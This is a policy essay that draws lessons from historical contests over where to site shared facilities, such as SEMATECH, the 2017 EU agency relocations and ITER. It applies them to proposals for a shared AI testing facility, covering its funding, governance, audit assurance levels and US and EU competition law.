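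Inman told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he had made the search public "partly to nail down the support of all the companies". He also wanted a community that would see MCC as economically important. Publicity may have helped secure the companies' support by making it awkward for any of them to push for its home city, or to drop out, while dozens of mayors and governors were watching.

MCC had 12 members by then, and many were direct competitors. Advanced Micro Devices, Motorola and National Semiconductor sold chips, and Control Data, Honeywell, NCR and Sperry sold computers. There seems to be no public record of how each company ranked the cities, so it is unclear whether any wanted MCC far from a rival. If some did, the choice of Austin went against their wishes, since Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices already had chip plants there.

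SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip makers, held a larger contest in 1987. It planned to develop better manufacturing methods on a budget of $250 million a year, of which Congress was preparing to pay up to $100 million. An industry panel was in charge of picking the site. Charles's *36 States Bid for Sematech Center* quotes an official saying the proposals had "overwhelmed" the panel. Physics Today's *SEMATECH Group Selects Austin, Texas, in Effort to Regain Chip Dominance* counts 135 sites in 34 states. The consortium cut the field to 12 states and gave them until 1 December to add information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State on Finalist List for Sematech Site*. On 6 January 1988, it announced its choice of Austin.

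SEMATECH did not choose the highest bidder. The Los Angeles Times (1991) later reported that California had offered $125 million in incentives. The Texas package was worth $68 million, according to an official report by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989). The directors still voted unanimously for Texas (Los Angeles Times, 1988). SSTI's *Deal’s Impact on Texas Operations Remains Unclear* repeats a newspaper figure of about $485 million for the Texas bid, but that figure appeared nearly 20 years later, and the 1989 report is the better source.

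By 1989 SEMATECH expected to spend about $200 million a year for five years, so the $57 million gap between the two offers was less than 6 per cent of its five-year budget. Tech Monitor attributes the choice to an existing building in Austin, strong state and local support, and the financial package. SEMATECH planned to start moving that same quarter, so a ready building may have been worth more to it than extra money.

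SEMATECH's temporary home was in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, near several members' headquarters. Their vote to leave suggests that being close to headquarters was not their main concern. The vote is little evidence about rivalry, though, because a board can settle its disagreements in private before voting unanimously.

The 11 losing finalists each received $50,000 to plan university research centres that SEMATECH might later fund. This inexpensive consolation prize gave those states a reason to keep supporting a project that depended on Congress for money.

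States later competed again to host SEMATECH. Area Development reports that New York gave it incentives worth $460 million in 2003 and 2008, that Texas provided $80 million in grants and loans in 2004 to keep it, and that SEMATECH then decided to move its largest research programme to Albany. Developers that wanted a permanent site would therefore need a contract tying the facility to its host. A testing site could move even more easily than a chip laboratory, since it would have to replace its processors every few years anyway.

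Members of MCC and SEMATECH pooled research that they all hoped to use. Unlike a shared testing site, neither consortium judged its members' products, so the members had less reason than AI developers would to care who was in charge.

### The 2017 votes on two EU agencies

After the UK decided to leave the European Union, two EU agencies had to move out of London: the European Medicines Agency, with about 900 staff, and the European Banking Authority, with about 170. In June 2017, the other 27 governments agreed on a procedure for choosing the new locations and promised to respect its outcome.

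The Council of the EU's *Procedure leading up to a decision on the relocation* (2017) lists six criteria: readiness by the date of Brexit, transport links, schools for staff members' children, jobs and health care for their families, business continuity, and the spread of agencies across the EU. The European Commission assessed each bid against these criteria. Bidders also had to state their financial terms, including whether the government would pay the rent and what other benefits it would offer the agency or its staff.

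In the first round, each government gave 3 points to its favourite city, 2 to its second choice and 1 to its third. A city won outright if 14 governments gave it 3 points. Otherwise, the top three cities advanced to a second round, in which each government had one vote and a city needed 14 to win. If none did, the top two advanced to a final round. If they tied, the minister chairing the meeting drew lots. The country that won the medicines agency could not also host the banking authority.

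Nineteen cities applied to host the EU medicines agency. ECO News' *Oporto is out of the game to receive the EU Medicines Agency* (2017) reports that Malta withdrew on the Friday before the vote and Croatia and Ireland withdrew on the morning of the vote, which left 16.

| | First round (points) | Second round (votes) | Final (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 9 | 13 |
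| Copenhagen | 20 | 5 | Out |

The Council published no tally, so these figures come from the press and unnamed officials. ECO News gives the first-round points, and Nordic Life Science's *Amsterdam selected as new location for EMA* gives the second-round votes. The figures are probably reliable, because the points that EUobserver (2017) reported for all 16 cities add up to 162, the total that 27 governments had to give.

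The final vote on where to host the EU drug agency tied because one government abstained. Italy's EU affairs minister said it was Slovakia, according to Baczynska's *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky-dip thriller*. The Estonian minister chairing the meeting then drew Amsterdam's ball from a glass bowl. Diplomats quoted by The Express Tribune thought this procedure had no precedent in the EU.

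He had to draw lots again the same evening, this time for the banking authority. Eight cities wanted to host it, and Paris, Dublin and Frankfurt reached the second round. Dublin came within one vote of winning that round, and Frankfurt was eliminated. The National's *Paris beats Dublin to host EU banking agency after Brexit* (2017) reports that another abstention left the final tied, and Paris won the draw. With one abstention, a tie meant 13 votes each. Dublin already had 13 in the second round, so it made no net gain from Frankfurt's elimination.

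### Evidence of strategic voting in 2017

The rules gave governments good reasons to cast votes that didn't match their true ranking. Sixteen of the 27 had a city competing for the medicines agency and would presumably give it their top score. Even if the other 11 had all given theirs to the same city, it would have had only 12 top scores including its own government's, two short of the 14 needed to win outright. The aim in the first round was therefore to finish in the top three, and a government could help its city do this by withholding points from close competitors.

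Bratislava, for example, came fourth with 15 points, five behind Amsterdam and Copenhagen. Suppose three governments that put Bratislava first each gave Amsterdam 2 points as their honest second choice. If they had given those points to a city with no chance, Amsterdam would have dropped to 14 and Bratislava would have advanced.

Governments planned their votes. Medical Xpress' *Amsterdam to host EU medicines agency* (2017) cites a diplomat who said his country had studied game theory to prepare. Scrip's *Political Bargaining Intensifies Before Vote On EMA’s New Home* described vote-swapping behind the scenes. After Dublin lost the draw to host the EBA, the Irish minister Simon Coveney wrote that the "strategy worked" but Ireland had been unlucky, according to RTÉ's *Paris edges out Dublin to host EBA* (2017).

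None of these reports identifies a government that ranked a city dishonestly. Ireland withdrew from the medicines contest hours before Dublin nearly won the banking authority, so it could have traded its withdrawal for votes, but this is an inference from the timing. Italy's minister rejected talk that allies had broken promises to support Milan.

The abstention looks more like a protest than a tactical move. By abstaining, Slovakia, if it was Slovakia, left the choice between the last two cities to chance. That would have made sense only for a government that didn't care which city won or wanted to show its displeasure.

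One reason the evidence is so thin is that the presidency and the Council's secretariat decided to destroy the ballot papers, which meant that nobody could later request them under the EU's access rules. Teffer (2017) reported this decision before the vote in *Evidence of agencies relocation vote 'will be destroyed'*. He also pointed out that a city could collect the most points and still lose to one with 14 top scores. If 14 governments had given city X 3 points and city Y 2, and the other 13 had given Y 3 and X nothing, X would have won with 42 points against Y's 67.

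### How the EU has changed its rules since

The EU stopped drawing lots at the next opportunity, the 2019 contest to host the new European Labour Authority. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (Bobek, 2021), advice to the EU's Court of Justice, records that the rules excluded lots and required further rounds of voting until one city had a majority. Bratislava won against Sofia, Nicosia and Riga.

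Governments still made that decision without the European Parliament, which challenged it in court. Italy and the city of Milan had already challenged the choice of Amsterdam. The EU Court of Justice ruled on both disputes in July 2022. According to Agence Europe's *CJEU rejects appeals challenging decisions to locate EMA’s seat in Amsterdam*, it rejected the challenges because the governments had acted collectively and not as the Council. But it also held that the power to choose an agency's seat belongs to the EU legislature, so Parliament and the Council now have to choose together.

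The European Parliament and the Council of the EU first chose an agency's seat together in February 2024, for the Anti-Money Laundering Authority. Nine cities applied. Each institution had 27 votes in a secret ballot, and a city needed at least 28 of the 54 to win, according to Hogan Lovells' *Frankfurt to host the EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority*.

The latest contest, for the EU Customs Authority, had a more elaborate procedure. The candidates were Liège, Zagreb, Lille, Rome, The Hague, Warsaw, Porto, Bucharest and Málaga. The Council of the EU's *Common Understanding on the process for selecting the seat* (2026) required Parliament and the Council to each shortlist two cities in simultaneous meetings on 25 March 2026. If exactly one city was on both lists, it won immediately. If the lists were identical or had no city in common, the two institutions voted together by secret ballot, with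 27 votes each.

| Joint round | Votes needed to win |
|---|---|
| First | 14 from each institution |
| Second | 41 of 54 |
| Third, repeated up to three times | 36 of 54 |
| If still undecided | A simple majority in the last repeat |

Parliament and the Council both shortlisted Lille and Rome, and Lille won by 36 votes to 18. LaPresse's *EU, Lille chosen as the headquarters for the new European Customs Authority* (2026) and Euronews' *Lille clinches bid to host EU customs authority* (2026) put the decision in the third round, whereas Eunews (2026) counts four rounds, perhaps because the third had to be repeated. With two candidates and 27 votes in each institution, each must give one city at least 14 votes unless someone abstains or spoils a ballot. Lille did not win in the first round, so either the two institutions favoured different cities or some votes were missing, though the reports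 do not mention this.

Rome and Lille, the finalists to host the EU Customs Authority, both offered buildings. Rome offered an entire building in its EUR district. Lille offered to pay for the authority's upkeep, according to The Brussels Times' *Lille secures EU Customs Authority seat amid final stages of reform*, and had invited EU representatives to see its building and an international school for staff children.

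This contest has the most specific report of strategic voting in any of these cases. Mediafax's *Bucureștiul, scos din cursa pentru găzduirea unei agenții importante a UE* cites unnamed sources who said that some members of the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, switched to Rome at the last moment to stop Lille from winning outright. This could work because of the shortlist rule. If the Council listed Lille and Rome while Parliament listed Lille and a third city, Lille would win at once. Adding Rome to Parliament's list forced a joint vote.

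The manoeuvre gained its supporters nothing. 24 Chasa's *Френският град Лил победи Рим за домакинство на Европейска митническа агенция*, which draws on Politico, reports that the party's preferred city, Warsaw, still missed the final. Holding the two meetings at the same time should have made such tactics harder, since neither institution could see the other's list, but members could still use them if they guessed well what the other would choose.

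The procedure also provides no tie-break if the last repeat of the third round ends 27 to 27, which would leave neither city with a simple majority. Two institutions with equal votes and opposite preferences could easily reach that result. A group of AI developers with an even number of votes would need to agree on a tie-break in advance, even if it was a lottery.

### ITER and payment to the side that gave way

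Bargaining over the site of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, lasted much longer than any of these votes. By late 2003 the remaining candidates were Cadarache in France, which the EU proposed, and Rokkasho in Japan. The EU had first chosen between Cadarache and Vandellòs in Spain. Spain withdrew Vandellòs, and Barcelona received the headquarters of the agency that manages Europe's contribution to the project.

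The six parties then split evenly. Russia and China supported the EU's site, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's. They had no rule for breaking the tie, and a ministerial meeting in December 2003 ended without a decision. Many commentators attributed the American position to anger at France over the Iraq war, but this is an inference, and the US government gave technical reasons. During 2004 the EU openly threatened to build the reactor with whichever partners would join, even without Japan, though outsiders could not tell whether it would have done so.

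In May 2005 the EU and Japan agreed on what the host and the non-host would each receive, without stating which of them would host. On 28 June the parties chose Cadarache. As the non-host, Japan would pay for about 10 per cent of construction but receive about 20 per cent of the industrial contracts, because the EU gave up some of its own share. Japan would also get about a fifth of the staff posts and European support for a Japanese director-general. The EU and Japan would each pay roughly €340 million for further fusion research facilities in Japan.

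Agreeing on the package before naming the host gives each party a reason to make both roles acceptable, since it might end up in either. Similarly, a cautious bidder in the sealed-bid siting scheme names a price at which it would be content with either outcome. The protection was weaker in practice because by May 2005 many observers already expected France to win.

Compensation can prolong a dispute, because a party that expects to be paid for giving way has a reason to hold out even after it has stopped hoping to win. Japan may have wanted the reactor throughout those 18 months, or it may have been waiting for better terms. The parties also divided contracts by national share, so companies in different countries made parts that had to fit together. Critics have blamed this arrangement for some of ITER's later delays.

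A similar package for AI developers might compensate the company farthest from the site with guaranteed remote access, a say in choosing the director, or help adapting its models. Evaluation posts would be worse compensation, because the company's nominee would then judge its rivals' models.

### The Square Kilometre Array and the division of a facility

The Square Kilometre Array is a radio telescope made of many antennas spread over long distances. Its two candidate hosts were a group of African countries led by South Africa, and Australia with New Zealand. A scientific advisory committee judged both sites suitable but preferred the African one. On 25 May 2012 the project's members nevertheless decided to use both.

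South Africa would host dishes for middle frequencies. Australia would host small antennas for low frequencies and another set of dishes for surveying the sky. When costs looked likely to exceed the budget in 2015, the members dropped Australia's survey dishes and kept the rest.

A candidate that lost outright might have withdrawn its money and expertise. Dividing the telescope avoided that risk but required two sets of roads, power supplies, computing centres and local staff. The division also overrode the committee's preference, which might make scientists less willing to spend months advising on a future site. There seems to be no documented case of a member misstating its preferences, although a candidate that foresaw a split would have had little reason to concede.

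The split did less scientific harm than it might have because low-frequency antennas and dishes are different instruments. An astronomer can use both, whereas each participant in the two-site models uses only the nearer site. AI developers could follow the telescope's example by dividing the work between sites instead of dividing the participants. One host could run the AI models while another examined training records and company practices, and every developer would go through both.

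### What each device prevented and what it cost

These contests had very different stakes and participants, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of each device. The entries in the table are therefore partly judgements.

| Device | Problem it reduced | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Bids that ignored basic requirements | Little control over the choice if nobody weights them |
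| Outside technical panel | A shortlist based purely on lobbying | Time and expert effort, which the sponsors may disregard |
| Secret ballot | Deals that depend on checking how others voted | No way to verify the count or expose manipulation |
| Lots | Deadlock after a tie | A result that no one can justify on its merits |
| Compensation | A walkout by the losing side | Money, and a reason to hold out for more |
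| Division | The exclusion of one host | Duplicate buildings and staff |

Before the 2017 votes on relocating two EU agencies, Teffer warned in *EU agencies relocation could still end in political bargaining* that the criteria had no weights, so the smartest lobbying might beat the best bid. The outcome partly supports him, since geographical spread was one of the six criteria, yet no eastern country won either agency. According to Agence Europe's *Amsterdam inherits European Medicines Agency and Paris gets European Banking Authority*, the French minister, whose country had just won the banking authority, said that readiness and speed had to take precedence this time. Because the criteria had no set weights, a winning country could decide after the vote which ones should count most.

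The business continuity criterion may have had more influence. The medicines agency had warned that many employees might quit if it moved to an unattractive city, and it identified Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Milan and Vienna as the five best cities for keeping staff. All three cities that reached the second round were on that list. Bird & Bird's *Amsterdam to host the European Medicines Agency after Brexit* reports that more than two-thirds of the staff favoured each of them. If the governments had picked three of the 16 cities at random, the chance that all three would come from those five would have been about 1 in 56. But cities that appeal to staff also tend to be large and well connected, so the governments may have preferred them for other reasons.

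This suggests that organisers of a testing site should ask evaluators where they would be willing to work and publish the answers before developers vote, since a site would be of little use if skilled evaluators refused to move there.

Outside panels can handle far more detail than ministers or chief executives. The US government used one in 1987 to help choose a site for the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned particle accelerator. A 21-member committee from the National Academies, working only from documents, cut 36 sites in 25 states to seven. A team from the Department of Energy then spent three and a half days at each finalist, Physics Today reports. The winning site was in Texas. Although the selection process was sound, Congress cancelled the project in 1993. Rising costs were a major reason. Another common explanation is that members from losing states lost interest once they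 had nothing to gain, though this effect is hard to separate from that of the costs.

Secret ballots protect voters from pressure. Nobody could catch a government that had promised its vote to two cities, so there was also less reason to buy such promises. Secrecy would have less effect among five developers, because each knows its own vote and can often guess the other four. If the result was 3 to 2 and two developers had campaigned openly for the losing site, everyone would know how the other three had voted. An independent clerk could at least keep the ballots sealed for some years so that researchers could later check the count.

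Drawing lots broke the tie in both 2017 contests on the day of the vote, as the governments had planned, but it did not settle whether Amsterdam was suitable. Italy asked the Court to order the Netherlands and others to produce information on that question, and to give the seat to Milan instead. FIRSTonline reports that the European Parliament, when it approved the move by 507 votes to 112, added conditions on the delivery of the temporary and permanent buildings that the Dutch had promised. The final court rulings came more than four and a half years after the draw. A group of developers that uses lots should therefore check beforehand that every site in the draw is ready and acceptable.

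### Contests that left little record

All of the main cases ended with a chosen site. A group of rivals that failed to agree on a location would probably leave no published bids, vote or lawsuit, and its members would have little reason to describe the failure. More than 200 other research consortia followed MCC after 1982, according to the IC² Institute, but public accounts of how they chose their sites are scarce. The public record therefore probably overstates how often competitors agree on a site.

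A successful site search is also weak evidence that a facility will last. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* describes how MCC nearly collapsed in little more than a decade, although its site search had attracted so much support.

The failure of U.S. Memories became public because the companies behind it were famous. Seven American technology companies announced the joint memory-chip maker in 1989, and several states competed to host its factory. It collapsed in January 1990, before it had built anything, because too few companies would invest. The states had been bidding before the venture's members had committed themselves. The organisers of a shared testing site could avoid this by getting developers to sign up to the funding and access terms before inviting any city or government to bid.

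## Proposals for a shared AI testing facility and its governing rules

Published proposals for outside testing generally either specify a host or need no common building, so competing developers don't have to agree on a site. Developers would still argue over security, timing, fees and secrecy, and could exaggerate about each.

### Who would host, pay and publish

The Federation of American Scientists has the most detailed plan for a building. It proposes an enlarged US centre, CAISI+, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The existing centre had about $10 million a year in funding in mid-2025. Congress would authorise CAISI+ for five years at first, and its auditors would review the centre after three. Less sensitive tests could run on computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

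Two features of the plan might put developers off. The centre's director would advise the President on AI risks and could issue emergency warnings, so a developer that volunteered a model might prompt a warning about it. The memo also suggests that technology companies could cover some of the costs through partnerships. A company that paid a large share would have some leverage over the centre that tested its models.

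*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a shared fund but no shared building. Each leading developer would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper suggests 0.05 per cent, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, as the central pool did in Gujarat, and would rotate them between companies. Five such contributions would total $50 million to $250 million, which could probably cover the running costs of a site like CAISI+.

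Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations, commercial and non-profit, do the auditing under a non-profit overseer. The overseer would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. The government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

| | CAISI+ | Assessment fund | Accredited private auditors |
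|---|---|---|---|
| Host | US Commerce Department | None; assessors work through secure remote systems or similar tools | None; auditors work partly on developers' premises |
| Who pays | Congress, perhaps with help from companies | Developers, plus philanthropists | Mostly developers for now; other models under study |
| Who governs | A director, with outside reviews | An independent non-profit that consults industry and civil society | An overseer with government-approved standards |
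| Access | Model weights, in an isolated core facility | Enough to assess the model while protecting its weights | Model internals, training records and staff |
| Reporting | Yearly reports to Congress | Set by future standards | Redacted public reports; full ones for boards and some regulators |

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified standard for models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, make the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and take no money from the developers concerned. CAISI+ would also both write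 safety benchmarks and run tests, so it would need a similar check.

### How much an audit takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company. At the top level, they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

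Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The paper's near-term goal for the leading developers is Level 2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

A shared site that received only a copy of a model would probably stay near level 1, however good its equipment, because its staff would have to trust that the copy matched the model in use. They could compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, but somebody independent would have to take the fingerprint of the model in use inside the developer's systems. Level 2 therefore seems to require people at the developer's premises whether or not a shared site exists.

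### International laboratories

Several proposals would have an international body host the facility instead of a single country. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for the lab's governance. It also covers protection against leaks and plans for responding to a global threat.

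The comparison with pathogens applies better to the facility's rules than to its building. A containment laboratory can keep a virus out of less secure places, but sending a model to a secure laboratory doesn't contain it, because the developer still has the original and there is now a second copy to guard.

Stanford HAI (2022), a university research institute, proposed a multilateral AI research institute housed at an established academic institution. The European think tank CFG favours tiered membership, which would let more countries join later, and considers a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form for public-private partnerships, a strong fit. Chatham House argues that a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, could broker access to leading models and compare them in ways no single lab could. These plans are mostly for research bodies, and a developer might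 be less willing to have its models tested at a university that also trains its future competitors.

### A cluster that rival states could trust

The Federation of American Scientists' memo refers to a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster" of 128 to 512 processors, from which it derives its estimate for CAISI+. It does not explain how two hostile governments would come to trust the cluster. The arrangement below is one possibility, based on what each side would have to fear.

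Neither government would accept processors that the other had supplied. They could jointly order 600 processors for a cluster that needs 512, then pick 88 at random and take them apart. If 30 of the 600 had been altered, the chance of finding at least one would be over 99 per cent. If only one had been altered, it would be about 15 per cent. Random inspection would probably miss a single altered processor, so the cluster would still need to be cut off from outside networks. Both sides would also have to read the software, guard the building together and agree in advance on which results could leave it.

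The choice of location involves a trade-off between the risks of theft and tampering. If the cluster were in one of the two countries, that country's government could seize the other's model weights. Putting it in a third country would reduce that danger, but both sides would have to trust the host's government and police. Alternatively, each country could host its own cluster and admit the other's inspectors. No weights would then cross a border, but each government would have far more opportunity to interfere with tests of its own models.

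None of this would prove that a state had submitted its best model. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) address the same problem, that a country could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. They propose a joint laboratory that would use both countries' top researchers and government money to build the best AI in the world, so that neither country would need to see the other's secret models. They don't specify where the laboratory would be or who would inspect it. A testing site could not use this solution because it doesn't build models. It would need something close to assurance level 4, which does not yet exist.

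### What developers could still misstate

Each proposal contains something that limits exaggeration, though usually for another purpose. The last column of the table goes beyond the proposals.

| Claim that could help a developer | Limit in a published proposal | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| "The site isn't secure enough for our weights" | One high security standard for the core facility | The developer must show how it meets the same standard at home |
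| "Our test is urgent" | A 30-day ceiling on early government access | A fixed calendar, in which an urgent test uses up the developer's next slot |
| "This finding is confidential" | Restricted reading on site; full reports for boards and some regulators | An outsider decides on redactions |
| "We spend little on AI" | A fixed percentage for every contributor | Audited figures that include rented computing |

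**Security.** CAISI+'s core would meet Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. A site at that level should withstand attack by a foreign state. AI labs reportedly fall short of it themselves, so a developer that refused to send its weights to a less secure site would be setting a higher standard than it meets. It might have a reason, since a site with several companies' models is a bigger target. Organisers could ask the developer to explain the difference in standards in writing and let an outside security team assess it.

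**Testing slots.** Executive Order 14409 calls for participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. If each test occupied the isolated core for that long, the site could run 12 tests a year. Five developers could have two slots each, leaving two for emergencies. A developer that took an emergency slot would give up its next regular one, to discourage false claims of urgency. This penalty would be weak for a company with no other release planned that year.

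**Redactions.** Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A few members of the audit team could read very sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A company claiming confidentiality could then limit how many people saw the evidence, but could not withhold it from all the auditors.

Under METR's contract with Anthropic, the developer decides what the public sees. A shared facility could give that decision to an outside reviewer. The evaluator and the developer would each submit a version of the report, and the reviewer would have to choose one without changes, as arbitrators do with salary figures in US baseball disputes. A developer that blacked out half the report would probably lose. The rule would discourage extreme demands, although both sides would still write what they expected the reviewer to accept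 rather than what they thought should be published.

**Fees.** Under the 0.05 per cent levy, a developer that hid $10 billion of AI spending would save $5 million. Companies that also build data centres for other products could keep disputing which spending counts. A developer that rents its processors has little capital spending, so it would pay almost nothing unless the levy also counted rent.

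**Board seats.** Koivula and Tlaie want developers consulted but not in control. A board of nine could achieve this, with three members from developers, three from the public and three independent experts. When a question has a numerical answer, such as how many days a developer may review a report before publication, the board could take the median of its members' answers.

Suppose the six outside members want 10, 14, 14, 20, 30 and 30 days, and the three developers' members all ask for 90. The median is 30. If the developers' members asked for 900, the median would still be 30, but the average would rise from 43 to 313. They can only move the median between the second-lowest and second-highest of the outside members' answers. The outside members serve the same purpose as phantom votes, except that they can change their minds when circumstances change. They can also be lobbied, so whoever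 appoints them must not depend on developers.

The outside members would have to declare their interests, as Brundage and colleagues require of auditors. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors recruited from AI companies often hold shares they cannot sell for some time. Many of the people best qualified to sit on such a board would also hold such shares.

### What rivals may lawfully decide together

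Under US competition law, courts automatically condemn some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing benefits against harms. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks most safety cooperation would survive the rule of reason, though fear of a lawsuit may still deter it.

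The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already covers much of what a testing site would do. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures, including those that set up and run facilities, under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the authorities can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. The protection applies only to people making or performing a contract, so an informal understanding between chief executives might not qualify.

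| Joint decision | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running a testing facility under a written contract | Fairly low | The Act covers facilities for joint research |
| Designing tests and sharing technical results | Fairly low | Courts would weigh the benefits |
| Sharing reports of incidents and vulnerabilities | Fairly low, if kept technical | It resembles the sharing of cyber threats |
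| Exchanging prices, costs or release dates | High | It could help rivals coordinate |
| Pausing whenever a rival's model fails a test | High | It could count as an agreement to restrict output |
| Setting conditions that shut out competitors | High | It could protect the members from competition |

The rule about pausing matters most for a shared site. Felstead examines a scheme in which several developers use the same auditor and all promise to pause if any of their models fails. Even with an independent auditor, one firm's failure would then suppress another firm's output. The risk of breaking competition law would be much lower if the site reported its results and each developer decided separately what to do. If a law required the pause, developers would not break competition law by complying.

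The same reasoning applies to choosing the site. Bids would reveal how much each developer values a site, which may be commercially sensitive, so an independent clerk should collect them. A median vote reveals only which location or form of governance each developer prefers. Developers' representatives should also take no part in allocating testing slots, because they could use that role to delay a rival's release. These are inferences from the general rules, as no court seems to have ruled on an AI testing site.

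Developers had little official guidance on collaborating with competitors in late 2026, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their guidelines in December 2024. The old guidelines had offered antitrust protection to research ventures that faced at least three independent rival efforts, and to collaborators with no more than 20 per cent of the market, so they would probably not have helped the leading AI developers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies sought comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had not issued one by July. It also notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models reach the market.

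In September the Justice Department was considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, and its competition chief offered to meet any lab with a concern. Developers can already ask the department to review a specific plan and say whether it would object. The department's answer would not bind private plaintiffs, who bring most US competition cases.

The developers disagree about whether they need an exemption for safety cooperation. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the government to consider one, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt the sharing of threat information. A shared testing site would need a broader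 exemption.

Competition specialists mostly oppose an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about engineers who had agreed not to bid competitively, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court rejected that argument, which suggests that a safety motive would not justify an agreement that plainly restricts competition.

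Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the research statute gives only partial protection. The warning applies more strongly to agreements to slow development than to joint testing, which is closer to what Congress meant the statute to cover.

In the EU, Regulation 2023/1066 exempts many joint research agreements, and its definition of research includes technical testing. For competitors, the exemption generally requires a combined market share of no more than 25 per cent. The leading developers might exceed that share and would then have to assess the agreement themselves. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint standards more favourably if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent and adoption is voluntary. A site open to every developer on equal terms would best fit those conditions.

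### Laws that would create demand for testing

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, is the bill most likely to create regular demand for outside testing in the United States, but it would also make a single site harder to justify. It would require large developers to undergo annual independent audits. According to BillTrack50's summary, the very largest would face continuous assessment by licensed "independent verification organizations". PolicyRisk describes this group as developers with revenue above $5 billion. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

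Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praises it for licensing competing verifiers and not writing a single method into law. The government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. A shared site could still fit this system if it were a secure building used by several licensed verifiers. This would save them the cost of building their own clusters without giving any of them a monopoly.

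A developer could try to stay out of the system by understating how much computing power it had used. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Splitting the work into stages would therefore not lower the total, but someone would have to check it.

The bill had not passed by the start of December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and that its Republican author hoped for a hearing in November. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress, its other author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it, possibly without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a new version that would override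 only less strict state laws. Unless the bill passed before the new Congress met in January, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Under a single federal standard, one set of tests could satisfy every regulator. If stricter state laws remained in force, the testing site would have to meet the strictest of them, and California might add the independent testing that its governor's recommendations call for. Testing methods fixed in 2026 could be obsolete within a year.

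InfoCom reports that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were drafting another bill in September that would let the Commerce Secretary order safety checks before a model's release. This would favour a government host such as CAISI+, because developers could no longer refuse to send their models. The White House Accord creates much weaker demand for testing because it is voluntary.

### The case against a single site

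A successful attack on a shared site could expose several companies' models at once. To reduce this risk, the Federation of American Scientists proposes an isolated core and a separate pool of computers for less sensitive work. It says the centre should not host model weights if the core can't be made secure enough in time. Construction would begin only 12 to 18 months after the go-ahead, and the centre would have access to classified government computers in the meantime. The secure facility that justifies the plan would therefore be unavailable for at least the first year.

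A single site might also lead everyone to rely on the same methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. If the only site used a flawed test, the error would affect every developer's results, and there would be no second result to reveal it. Chatham House argues for a common institution because comparing models requires giving them the same tests. Both points are sound, and a site could partly satisfy both by running a common set of tests and reserving time for outside teams to use their own methods. Koivula and Tlaie would similarly let the list of approved methods change as the technology does.

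The most serious objection is that tests at a separate site miss much of the risk. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", which occur when auditors examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole. A model can pass every test at the site and still cause harm because its developer monitors it badly or gives it too much access inside the company. CAISI+ would find it easier to learn what a model can do than how its developer handles it.

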